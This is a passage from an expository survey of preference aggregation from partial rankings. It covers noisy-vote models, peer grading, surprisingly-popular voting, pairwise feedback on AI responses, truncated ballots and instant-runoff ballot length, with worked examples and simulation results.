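These totals can be far below the bounds of order nm that Service and Adams proved for nearly best Borda winners, because those bounds apply to procedures that end with proof of the result. After 6,000 comparisons in a city of 200,000, nearly all residents have answered no questions, and their answers could still overturn the ranking. The guarantee comes entirely from how the city chose whom to ask. Lee and colleagues conclude that the public must trust the organiser to draw voters and pairs honestly and to protect the draw from manipulation.

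The draw also fails if people choose which questions to answer. Suppose 60 per cent of residents slightly prefer a to b and skip the question half the time, while the other 40 per cent strongly prefer b and always answer. Out of every 100 residents asked, 30 answer for a and 40 for b, so b appears to win with 57 per cent. Collecting more answers in this way makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

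### Disagreement and error

When residents split 60–40 over whether to build a park or a car park, the split reflects a real difference in preferences, and neither side is mistaken. The city wants the ranking that the whole electorate would produce. Other tasks, such as ordering countries by population or essays by quality, have a correct ranking, and the aim is to recover it from answers that contain errors.

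The most common model of such errors goes back to Condorcet and is named after the statistician Colin Mallows. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes a voter who compares every pair of alternatives, gets each one right with the same probability p > 1/2, and starts again if the answers contain a cycle. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p and d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order.

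For example, let the true ranking be a, b, c and let p be 0.75, so that φ is 1/3.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 52% |
| b, a, c | 1 | 17% |
| a, c, b | 1 | 17% |
| b, c, a | 2 | 6% |
| c, a, b | 2 | 6% |
| c, b, a | 3 | 2% |

Voters rank a above b with probability 0.75 and a above c with probability 0.87. In general, the expected share of voters who order any given pair correctly is at least p, so near-ties cannot occur in this model, however many alternatives there are.

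Relatively few voters are therefore needed to find the true ranking. When n voters rank everything, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong on a given pair to e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). With p = 0.75 and ten alternatives, 55 rankings are enough for all 45 majorities to be right with 95 per cent confidence, and 93 are enough with 100 alternatives. If p is only 0.55, ten alternatives take 1,361 rankings.

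Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah proved that the number of rankings has to grow like log m under any voting rule. Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny and every other rule that returns the majority order whenever one exists achieve this rate. Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest rankings.

Plurality does far worse if the aim is the whole ranking. The chance that an alternative comes first on a ballot shrinks by a factor of φ with each place in the true order. With ten alternatives and p = 0.75, the ninth comes first on one ballot in about 9,800 and the tenth on one in about 29,500, so tens of thousands of ballots may not show which of the two is better. The number of ballots plurality requires grows exponentially with m. Borda gives points for every place, and a number of ballots polynomial in m is enough.

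### One true ranking, many voters

If voters share a true ranking, the organiser can also combine answers from different panels. When one panel's majority ranks A above B and another's ranks B above C, the organiser can infer that A ranks above C, provided both majorities are right. This inference can fail when voters want different things, because a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

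The organiser can therefore sort the alternatives once for the whole group. Sorting ten alternatives takes at most 22 questions. With p = 0.75, putting each question to a new panel of 49 voters keeps the chance of any wrong majority below 5 per cent. This takes 1,078 comparisons, and no voter has to answer more than one. Asking 55 voters about each of the 45 pairs would take 2,475. For 100 alternatives, merge sort with panels of 75 takes about 43,000 comparisons, compared with about 460,000 for all pairs. More refined methods need only on the order of m log m comparisons in total.

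If the organiser cannot choose questions as the answers come in, every pair must be compared enough times. In *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020) extended the Mallows model to voters who each rank only some of the alternatives. They proved that on the order of log(m/δ) comparisons per pair are enough to recover the true ranking with probability 1 − δ, and that no method can achieve this with a lower order of comparisons in the worst case.

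Asking each voter to rank more alternatives reduces the number of voters needed, but not the number of comparisons needed for each pair. For ten alternatives and p = 0.75, about 250 voters who each rank five alternatives supply as many answers per pair as 2,475 voters who each compare two. An organiser with fewer answers can still get an approximate ranking. The method that Fotakis and colleagues analyse places every alternative close to its true position, and the error shrinks as more voters submit rankings.

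In the model, a voter who sees only the best and the worst of 100 alternatives chooses wrongly as often as one who sees two neighbours in the true order, even though the first choice is easier. But the model also excludes neighbours that are almost impossible to tell apart, such as two films with nearly equal takings.

In the Plackett–Luce model, the difficulty depends on the alternatives' hidden strengths. Each voter fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each time among the remaining alternatives with probabilities proportional to strength. An alternative with strength 1 loses to one with strength 3 in 75 per cent of comparisons, but to one with strength 1.02 in only 50.5 per cent.

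*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) examines how much data is needed to estimate the strengths when they lie within a fixed range. It counts each item given to a voter as one assignment, so 100 voters who each rank five items make 500 assignments. The number of assignments must grow at least in proportion to m, and order m log m is enough if the organiser assigns items at random. Splitting each partial ranking into pairs and treating the pairs as independent still gives a result within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

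This is much less than order log m for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, because small errors in the strengths are acceptable here, even though they can reverse two items that are almost equally strong. Random assignment matters because it connects the items well. If no voter ranks items from one group together with items from another, the data contain no comparison between the two groups.

Which comparisons voters leave out may also depend on their rankings, as when they report only their favourites. *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) shows that many established methods can then return the wrong order. For each pair, the paper's algorithm counts only the rankings that reveal its order, and it collects data until the differences are clear enough to identify the top k. It works for a broad class of models that includes Mallows and Plackett–Luce,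 but it still assumes that all voters tend towards one underlying order. It would not correct the poll in which supporters of *a* often skipped the question.

### Students who grade each other

Online courses with thousands of students cannot pay teachers to mark every essay. In *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014) study a method in which each student ranks a bundle of k essays by other students, and each essay appears in k bundles. An essay earns Borda points in each bundle, and its total determines its place in the overall ranking.

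To be certain of the whole order, the organiser would have to include every pair of papers in at least one student's bundle, just as a fixed questionnaire must include every pair. Seven students can cover every pair of seven papers by ranking three each, using the bundles 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. In a class of 1,000, each student would have to rank at least 33 papers.

If an approximate order is enough, k doesn't have to grow with class size. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris proved that when all students rank their bundles correctly, the points put an expected share of at least 1 − O(1/k) of all pairs in the right order, provided no two papers appear together in more than one bundle. Without that condition, the guarantee is 1 − O(1/√k).

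The reason is the number of different papers each paper is compared with, which is k(k − 1) if none repeats. If two papers are a tenth of the class apart, the better one wins about k²/10 more comparisons on average, while luck in the draw changes the difference by an amount of order k. Luck can therefore reverse the order of two papers only if they are within about 1/k of the class of each other, and such pairs make up a share of order 1/k of all pairs. If bundles overlap heavily, a paper is compared with the same few others repeatedly, and an unlucky draw counts several times.

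The proof's constants are too large to be useful in practice. The better guarantee is about 1 − 49/k, which is positive only when k is at least 50. The evidence for small bundles comes from simulations with about 1,000 papers, which gave these percentages of correctly ordered pairs.

| Papers per student | Random bundles | No two papers together twice | Groups of k students with the same k papers |
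|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 77.1 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 84.3 |
| 12 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.3 |

When each student ranks eight papers, which takes at most 16 comparisons, the bundles contain at most 5.5 per cent of all pairs. Ranking the papers by points still puts 94 per cent of all pairs in the correct order, a Kendall's tau of 0.88.

In the simulations for the third column, the class consisted of separate groups with no comparisons between them. With eight papers per student, each group had 57 papers. The method still worked because the organiser allocated papers at random, so a paper's place in its group was a good estimate of its place in the class. It would fail if one group contained most of the good papers.

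The researchers then let the graders make mistakes. In the noisiest version, students' chances of ordering a pair correctly ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and better students were better graders. When each student graded a random bundle of eight papers, Borda still ordered 88.3 per cent of pairs correctly. A rival method, which adopts the students' comparisons one bundle at a time and skips any that contradict those already adopted, fell from 97.2 per cent with perfect graders to 74.0 per cent. A later paper, *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016), proved that when students grade correctly, Borda is the best of a class of simple rules that use only a paper's positions in the bundles that contain it.

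### When most voters are wrong

All of these results assume that voters are more often right than wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each voter is independently right with probability above 1/2, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and if the probability is below 1/2, it becomes less reliable. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time with 11 voters and about 2 per cent of the time with 101.

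More comparisons make this problem worse, but asking a different question can help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) builds on a method that asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is the question "Is São Paulo the capital of Brazil?" Suppose 60 per cent wrongly say yes and expect 90 per cent of people to agree. The other 40 per cent know that the capital is Brasília, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is then 82 per cent for "yes" and 18 per cent for "no". The method picks "no" because its actual share, 40 per cent, is higher than predicted. This works because people who know the right answer often know about the common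 mistake, and people who make the mistake don't expect much disagreement.

The researchers applied this idea to rankings in an experiment with 432 online participants. The task was to rank 36 countries by population, 36 films by box-office takings and 36 paintings by auction price. Each question showed five items, and participants gave their own view and predicted other people's. One version of the method corrects the answers for each set of five before combining the sets, and another combines the sets before correcting.

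Correcting each set first produced rankings closer to the truth, measured by Kendall's tau, than Borda, Copeland and other common rules did from the votes alone. The advantage was especially large for paintings, whose prices few people know. Combining first also beat the common rules, except the Schulze method, which matched it. Having participants pick two items and predict other people's two picks worked about as well as having them rank all five. A model fitted to the answers estimated the share of experts at below 20 per cent.

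In their experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used the true ranking to choose sets of items six places apart, which an ordinary organiser cannot do. Their theoretical guarantee also requires the experts to be numerous enough and accurate enough compared with everyone else. The method makes sense only if there is a correct answer to find. If 60 per cent of residents want a car park but overestimate how many others agree, that overestimate is no reason to build a park.

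### One or two comparisons per voter

Companies that train AI language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer, usually without recording who gave which answer. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) examine what can be learned from such data about a population whose members want different things.

In this model, each response has a list of numbers, which could measure features such as length and formality. Each voter has a weight for every feature and values a response at the weighted sum of its numbers. The overall size of the weights is the same for everyone, so that no voter counts more than another.

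One comparison per voter is then enough to find a response with nearly the highest average value. The organiser can pick pairs that differ in random directions and record the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one for each answer. The average of these directions over many voters points the same way as the voters' average weights, which determine the average value of every response. The number of voters needed grows polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required.

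One comparison per voter cannot show how much voters disagree. Suppose half the voters in one population want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In a second population, half want formal responses, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length. Whenever two responses differ, the votes split 50–50 in both populations. Yet voters in the first population disagree sharply about a long response with a neutral tone, while voters in the second are indifferent to it.

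Two comparisons per voter are enough to tell the two populations apart. The organiser asks each voter to choose between a long formal response and a short casual one, and then between a long casual response and a short formal one. Voters in the first population choose the same length both times, while voters in the second choose the same level of formality. Ge and colleagues prove that two linked comparisons per voter are enough to determine the full distribution of weights, and so to choose a response that balances average value against inequality, or a set of responses that suits different groups. A single comparison is enough if voters can also indicate whether their preference is strong.

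Without such structure, an organiser may need m − 1 linked comparisons from a voter just to learn how often each alternative is the favourite. Here two are enough because the features connect all the responses and the organiser can produce a pair that differs in any direction. A city with ten fixed proposals cannot invent new ones to make its questions more informative. The result also depends on the weighted sum accurately describing what people value. If some voters like long responses only when they are formal, the average direction can lead to a response that is not the best on average.

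## How does accuracy change with the share of each ranking that is known?

The city cannot always control which answers it gets. Some residents leave its website after a few questions, and others rank only their favourites. The city may end up with 80 per cent of the possible comparisons and want to know how close the resulting order is to the one that full rankings would give. Researchers usually study this by simulation. They generate complete rankings, remove part of each, and compare the aggregate rankings before and after.

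### Deleting comparisons at random

Colley and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 100 voters and between 3 and 18 alternatives. They deleted randomly chosen comparisons in steps of 10 per cent until 10 per cent remained. At each step they ranked the alternatives again and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the new order matched the one from complete rankings. They averaged each result over 100 profiles.

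They generated the profiles in two ways. Under impartial culture, each voter's ranking is equally likely to be any of the m! possible ones, regardless of the other voters' rankings. Under the urn model, voters can copy earlier voters. The urn starts with one copy of every ranking, and each voter draws a ranking and returns it with extra copies before the next voter draws. The second voter has a 10 per cent chance of drawing one of the extra copies in one version of the model and a 50 per cent chance in the other. Later voters are increasingly likely to repeat an earlier ranking. With 18 alternatives, 100 voters hold on average about 23 different rankings in the first version and five in the second.

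Longer lists required a much larger share of the comparisons.

| Alternatives | Comparisons needed for an average tau of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | About 20% |
| 10 | About 70% |
| 18 | About 90% |

In the 10 per cent urn model with more than about ten alternatives, deleting 10 to 20 per cent of the comparisons was enough to lower tau below 0.5, which means that more than a quarter of all pairs were in the wrong order. Impartial culture required even more comparisons than the urn models.

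### Divisiveness

The experiment ranked the alternatives by divisiveness, not by support. Divisiveness measures how much voters disagree about an alternative. Calculating it for an alternative b takes three steps.

1. Choose another alternative, such as c, and split the voters into those who prefer b to c and those who prefer c to b.
2. Find b's normalised Borda score within each group, and take the difference between the two scores.
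3. Do the same with every other alternative in place of c, and average the differences.

In the five-voter profile from the first section, voters 1, 2 and 5 prefer b to c and give b an average score of 0.78. Voters 3 and 4 prefer c to b and give b an average of 0.50, so the difference is 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.42 with d in place of c, and 0 with a in place of c. The three differences average 0.23.

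| | Borda score | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Alternative a comes third under Borda but is the most divisive, because two voters put it first and three put it last. Alternative b has the most support and is the least divisive.

Estimating divisiveness takes more answers from each voter than estimating Borda scores. A Borda score depends only on the pairwise shares, so each answer is useful on its own. Divisiveness also depends on whether the voters who prefer b to c are the same ones who prefer b to d, so both answers must be known for the same voter. If 70 per cent of comparisons are known, both answers are known in only 49 per cent of cases.

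The measure can also depend on very small groups. In the five-voter profile, only voter 4 prefers d to b, so if the organiser loses that answer, the group preferring d is empty. Counting the difference as zero then lowers b's divisiveness from 0.23 to 0.07, while its Borda score, recalculated from the remaining answers, rises only from 0.67 to 0.73.

An example from Colley and colleagues is more extreme. Nine of ten voters put b first and c last among six alternatives, and the tenth does the reverse. That one voter gives both b and c a divisiveness of 1, the highest possible value. A version of the measure that gives less weight to lopsided splits reduces both to 0.36 and makes two other alternatives the most divisive. The deletion experiment used the unweighted version. It did not separate the drop in tau caused by small groups from the drop caused by lost links, or measure how deletion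 affects an ordinary Borda or Copeland ranking.

### A comparable curve for Borda

For Borda under impartial culture, we can calculate the expected tau directly. Let q be the share of comparisons that remain. The organiser scores each alternative by its share of wins against each rival, averaged over all rivals.

1. About qn voters remain for each pair, so deletion adds an error with a variance of (1 − q)/(4qn) to each pairwise share.
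2. The gap between two alternatives' scores combines their shares against every rival. Its error has a variance of 2m/(m − 1)² times that amount.
3. Even with complete rankings, the gap varies by chance from one profile to another, with a variance of m(m + 1)/(6n(m − 1)²).
4. The ratio of the error's variance to the gap's own variance is therefore

r = 3(1 − q) / (q(m + 1))

With 100 voters or more, both the gap and its error are close to normally distributed, which gives

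expected tau = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(√r)

| Comparisons known | 4 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 18 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

With 18 alternatives and 90 per cent of the comparisons, a Borda ranking has an expected tau of 0.92, compared with about 0.5 for divisiveness. The Borda ranking also becomes more accurate as the list grows, because each alternative has more rivals and the errors against them partly cancel out. A group ranking 18 proposals by support therefore has no reason to think it needs 90 per cent of the comparisons. For four alternatives, the calculation shows no advantage for Borda. Its tau at 20 per cent is 0.36, below the 0.5 for divisiveness, although the divisiveness figure is rough and also covers the urn models.

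The formula does not include the number of voters because, under impartial culture, the alternatives differ in support only by chance, and a larger electorate has smaller gaps in support as well as smaller errors. When there are real differences in support, the gaps stay the same while the errors shrink, so the number of comparisons matters much more than the share. In the previous section, 6,000 comparisons, less than 0.1 per cent of the nine million possible in a city of 200,000, were enough to estimate ten Borda scores to within 0.05.

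### How much 80 per cent of the comparisons reveals

Colley and colleagues do not describe restoring deleted comparisons by transitivity, which is possible if the organiser keeps each voter's answers together. "80 per cent" can therefore mean 80 per cent of the answers or 80 per cent of the comparisons that follow from them, and these quantities are very different.

Suppose each comparison survives with probability q, independently of the others, and take two alternatives that are d places apart in a voter's ranking. Their own comparison is missing with probability 1 − q. Each of the d − 1 alternatives between them offers a way to infer the answer, which works if both of its comparisons survive. This has probability q². The pair therefore stays unknown with probability at most

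(1 − q)(1 − q²)^(d − 1)

The true figure is lower for pairs at least three places apart, because longer chains of answers can also settle them. If q is 0.8, the upper limit is 20 per cent for neighbours, 7 per cent for alternatives two places apart, and 0.3 per cent for those five places apart. Averaging over all pairs shows how much an organiser can recover.

| Alternatives | Known at least, if 80% of comparisons survive | Known at least, if 50% survive |
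|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 58% |
| 10 | 94% | 72% |
| 18 | 97% | 82% |

Transitivity fills in more missing comparisons as the list gets longer. The pairs still unknown are mostly neighbours in the ranking, and swapping two neighbours changes each one's Borda total by only one point. But the method needs answers that share items, so that they can be chained together, and, as with sorting, one wrong answer can lead to wrong inferences about other pairs.

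Accuracy can depend more on which comparisons are known than on how many. A voter's ranking of 18 alternatives contains 153 pairs, and the 17 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking (11 per cent) are enough to determine all of it. Knowing only the other 136 (89 per cent) leaves 4,181 possible rankings, because none of them settles the order of two neighbours.

The city could reach about 80 per cent of the comparisons on its 20 proposals in several ways.

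| What the 1,000 residents supply | What the city does not know |
|---|---|
| 80% of each resident's comparisons, at random | At most 3% of pairs after transitivity |
| 800 full rankings | Everything about the other 200 residents |
| A ranking of 18 random proposals each | Where two proposals belong on each ballot |
| A ranking of the top 11 proposals each | The order of the bottom nine on each ballot |

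Under plurality, the top-11 rankings give the exact result, while the rankings of 18 random proposals omit the favourite of about one resident in ten. The 800 full rankings give a good estimate under any rule if the 200 missing residents are a random sample, but even a clear result may be wrong if the missing residents all come from one district.

### Random subsets and top choices

In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron (2020) compared two ways to choose which alternatives each voter ranks when voters can rank only k of them. Voters rank either a random set of k alternatives or their top k, which is called a truncated ballot. Bentert and Skowron judged each method by the true score of the alternative it selects, as a share of the best score.

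Truncated ballots have poor worst-case guarantees. When each voter ranks only their top k of m proposals and k is small, the best possible method guarantees a winner with only slightly more than k/m of the highest Borda score. For top-five ballots and 20 proposals, the guarantee is 28 per cent.

In the worst case for the city's 1,000 residents, all 20 proposals earn about the same number of points from the visible part of the ballots, and the city picks x. Proposal x is first on 224 ballots and last on the other 776, so its true total is about 4,260 points. Proposal y is first on another 224 ballots and sixth on the rest, just below the five visible places, so its true total is about 15,120. The city has no reason to prefer y to x based on the top-five ballots.

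An alternative's minimax score is the number of voters who prefer it to its strongest opponent. Bentert and Skowron proved that no method using truncated ballots can guarantee more than 1/(m − k) of the best minimax score, or 7 per cent for the city's top-five ballots. Under Copeland there is no guarantee. In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) constructed a profile in which the winner under truncated ballots loses to every other alternative.

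When each voter ranks a random subset of the alternatives, accuracy is guaranteed with high probability once enough voters take part. Under Borda, random sets of two are enough, as in the previous section, and the number of voters needed for a given accuracy grows roughly like m/k, where m is the number of alternatives and k is the size of each set. Minimax needs separate information about each pair, so the number grows roughly like m²/k². With 50 alternatives and 1,000 voters, random sets of two cover each pair 0.8 times on average, while sets of eight cover it 23 times.

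The simulations by Bentert and Skowron fit these figures. They used 50 alternatives and up to 1,000 voters, who each ranked 2, 5 or 8 alternatives, with 500 runs for each combination. For Borda, a few hundred voters who each compared two random alternatives were usually enough to find an alternative with nearly the best score. Minimax required about 1,000 voters who each ranked eight alternatives to produce good results.

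Truncated ballots did better than random subsets under Borda when all rankings were equally likely, but random subsets did much better in two models where preferences had some structure. In the first, voters and alternatives had random positions on a line, and voters preferred nearer alternatives. In the second, voters belonged to three groups, and each group's rankings were scattered around its own central order.

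Short ballots can fail, for example, when 50 budgets are evenly spaced along a line and voters are spread evenly along it. Each budget, except those at the ends, is in the top two of about 4 per cent of voters, so ballots truncated to the top two show an almost complete tie. Yet a budget in the middle has a normalised Borda score of about 0.62, compared with about 0.25 for one at either end, because it is a reasonable compromise for many voters who do not put it in their top two. Random pairs reveal this difference because voters also compare alternatives they neither love nor hate.

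The two options also require very different amounts of work, since comparing two random alternatives takes one answer, while finding a voter's top two among 50 through pairwise comparisons takes up to 54. Picking favourites from a list may be easier than this figure suggests. Even so, the random pairs did well with far less information, since each pair supplies one bit and a top-two ballot supplies about eleven.

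All these tests measured only the score of the selected alternative. Bentert and Skowron point out that random subsets can also be used to produce a ranking or estimate every score. Truncated ballots are less suited to that because they contain little information about the alternatives that few people like.

### How similar the voters are

A method can score highly without finding the right winner. Ayadi and colleagues measured how often truncated ballots produce the right winner. For Borda, they gave each unranked alternative the average of the points left on the ballot. For majority-based rules, they counted every ranked alternative as preferred to every unranked one, and ignored pairs in which the voter had ranked neither.

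The rankings come from the Mallows model, in which φ sets how widely votes vary around a central order. When φ is 1, the model is the same as impartial culture, and smaller values make the votes more similar. The table shows how often top-two ballots produced the true winner among seven alternatives, in 1,000 profiles per setting.

| Rule | φ = 0.8, 100 voters | φ = 0.8, 500 voters | φ = 0.9, 100 voters | φ = 0.9, 500 voters | φ = 1, 500 voters |
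|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 85% | 99% | 77% | 87% | 58% |
| Copeland | 82% | 98% | 62% | 84% | 43% |
| Minimax | 87% | 98% | 74% | 87% | 53% |
| Ranked pairs | 87% | 99% | 73% | 86% | 52% |
| IRV | 88% | 97% | 74% | 85% | 59% |

Similarity between voters affected accuracy more than the choice among these rules did. Adding voters helped when their rankings clustered around a shared central order, because each voter added evidence for the same favourite. It made almost no difference under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely.

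That last column is consistent with the good results for truncated ballots under impartial culture in Bentert and Skowron's experiments, because the two studies measure different things. When every ranking is equally likely, all alternatives have similar Borda scores. These near-ties make the right winner hard to find, but they also mean that a wrong winner's score is only slightly lower.

A rule that gives more weight to the top of the ballot depends less on the rankings that are missing from the bottom, though this does not make it a better rule. The harmonic rule, for example, gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. With top-two ballots, seven alternatives and 500 voters, it chose the same winner as it would have from complete rankings in 95 per cent of profiles when φ was 0.9 and in 86 per cent under impartial culture.

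Ayadi and colleagues also looked for the shortest ballot that gave the right winner in all 1,000 of their profiles, with 7 to 20 alternatives. For Borda, this length varied with φ and the number of voters as follows:

| φ | 1,000 voters | 2,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Favourite only | Favourite only |
| 0.8 | Top two | Favourite only |
| 0.9 | Top 70% of alternatives | Top 40% of alternatives |
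| 1 | All but the last place | All but the last place |

The other rules based on full rankings gave similar results, except for the harmonic rule, which again needed less. For 20 alternatives, the top 70 per cent of a ballot determines 92 per cent of all comparisons, and the top 40 per cent determines 65 per cent. Doubling the number of voters therefore reduced the comparisons needed from each voter by more than a quarter.

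The rest of the ranking can be unreliable even when the winner is this easy to find. When φ is 0.8 and 2,000 voters name only their favourite among 20 alternatives, the best alternative gets about 405 votes on average and the second best about 324, so the winner is clear. The two worst get about seven and six votes, so their order depends almost entirely on luck, whereas full ballots would contain 2,000 direct comparisons between them.

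Small groups of voters need to rank more candidates. Ayadi and colleagues drew random samples from the complete Dublin North ballots, which rank twelve candidates. With 50 voters and only each voter's top three choices, the harmonic rule found the true winner in 92 per cent of samples, IRV in 82 per cent, and the other rules in about 75 per cent.

### Short ballots under instant-runoff voting

Truncation is a particular problem for IRV because a ballot stops counting once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. Many American cities nevertheless limit how many candidates voters can rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five, while Maine lets voters rank everyone.

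*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2022) proved that each ballot length can produce a different winner. The example below adapts the paper's construction to 24 voters with full rankings.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a, d, c, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 6 | b, a, c, d |
| 6 | c, a, b, d |
| 3 | d, b, a, c |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |

If voters can rank only one candidate, a wins with seven votes. If they can rank two, d is eliminated first and its five ballots pass to b and c, leaving b with nine votes, c with eight and a with seven. Candidate a is eliminated next. All of a's ballots list d second, so they no longer count, and b wins by nine votes to eight. If voters can rank three candidates, a's ballots pass to their third choices and c wins by 13 to 11.

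| Places on the ballot | Comparisons known | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | a |
| 2 | 83% | b |
| 3 | 100% | c |

So 83 per cent of the comparisons can give the wrong winner, and a different winner from the one that 50 per cent gives. The construction works for any number of alternatives, m, from three upwards, and can produce up to m − 1 different winners. For more than three alternatives, it requires at least 2m² − 2m voters, which is 24 for four alternatives and 760 for twenty. The result can also alternate between two winners as the ballot gets longer, so a longer ballot does not always bring the result closer to the true one.

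Such extreme cases were rare in simulations. For up to ten alternatives, Tomlinson and colleagues found that varying the ballot length produced about two different winners on average. But short ballots often produced a different winner than full ballots did. With 1,000 voters and every ranking equally likely, ballots with three places produced the full-ballot winner less than half the time once there were 12 alternatives.

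When voters and alternatives lay on a line, ballots that ranked only three places already gave the right winner less than half the time with nine alternatives. Ballots that ranked more than half of the alternatives almost always gave the right winner. Short ballots also did badly on a line under Borda. Voters who agree on how the alternatives are arranged can still have very different favourites, so this structure does not help short ballots the way a shared central ranking does.

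Tomlinson and colleagues also shortened the ballots from 168 real elections. The ballot length changed the winner in 42 of them (25 per cent). Of these, 41 had two different winners across the ballot lengths, and one, with 26 candidates and 104 voters, had three. An earlier study by Ayadi, Ben Amor, Lang and Peters found the same winner at every length, but it covered only five elections. The larger collection makes truncation look riskier. Real elections still had fewer different winners than simulated ones, which Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to the small number of front-runners in most real contests.

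The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, was one of the cases sensitive to ballot length. Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, but Bob Kiss won the instant-runoff count. When Tomlinson and colleagues resampled the voters' ballots at random and limited each to two places, Wright and Kiss won about equally often.

The 25 per cent figure is approximate because it rests on the assumption that people given a shorter ballot would write the same ranking and stop earlier. Some might instead drop a hopeless favourite to make room for a front-runner. Many of the original ballots were also incomplete, and about a third of the elections let voters rank at most four candidates, so the full preferences might have produced yet another winner. De Panafieu and colleagues note that a truncated ballot can only approximate the IRV winner, while an interactive protocol is guaranteed to find it.

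### Spending a fixed budget of questions

Truncated ballots record the top of each voter's ranking in detail. An organiser could instead collect a rough version of the whole ranking by asking voters to split the alternatives into an upper and a lower half, then split each half again. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, compared this method with asking voters for the best remaining alternative, the worst, or both.

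In the main experiments, 100 voters chose a committee of 50 from 100 candidates. The correct committee was the 50 candidates with the highest Borda scores. Each question had a price, and the organiser had a fixed budget. If a voter's answers had not yet separated some candidates, each received the average of the points for the places they occupied as a group. Accuracy depended on how many members of the resulting committee did not belong to the correct one.

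Halving gave the best results at almost every budget, both under impartial culture and when voters and candidates had random positions on a plane. Under impartial culture, it reached perfect accuracy at a budget of about 130,000, which is roughly what full rankings require under the same formula. Sorting all 100 candidates by repeated halving takes about 1,340 units per voter, or 134,000 in total, while naming them one at a time from the top would take about 776,000 in total. Any reduction from full rankings therefore comes from stopping early and accepting some wrong members.

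The committee's size may favour halving, because the first question asks voters for their top 50 candidates and the organiser wants a committee of exactly 50. Asking everyone that question takes 20,000 comparisons, about 15 per cent of the number needed for full rankings. A city that wants to know which proposal came first might learn more by asking about the top of the ballot.

The results also depend on how much effort each question is assumed to take. The formula for human voters gives picking a favourite from 100 candidates an effort score of 152, and dividing all 100 into two halves a score of 200. Someone with a clear favourite can name it at once, but has to consider many other candidates to find their top 50. Zimet and colleagues chose the formula because it satisfies several reasonable conditions, such as giving a more even division a higher score. They did not measure how hard people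 find the questions, but suggest doing so in future experiments. They also tested a formula based on computing time, which would suit software agents, and halving did best under that formula too.

Spreading the comparisons equally across voters usually worked slightly better than completing one voter's ranking before moving on to the next. The exception was when nearly all voters agreed, because one full ranking is then a good guide to the others. Every strategy did worst when rankings were widely scattered or voters were split into two opposed camps.
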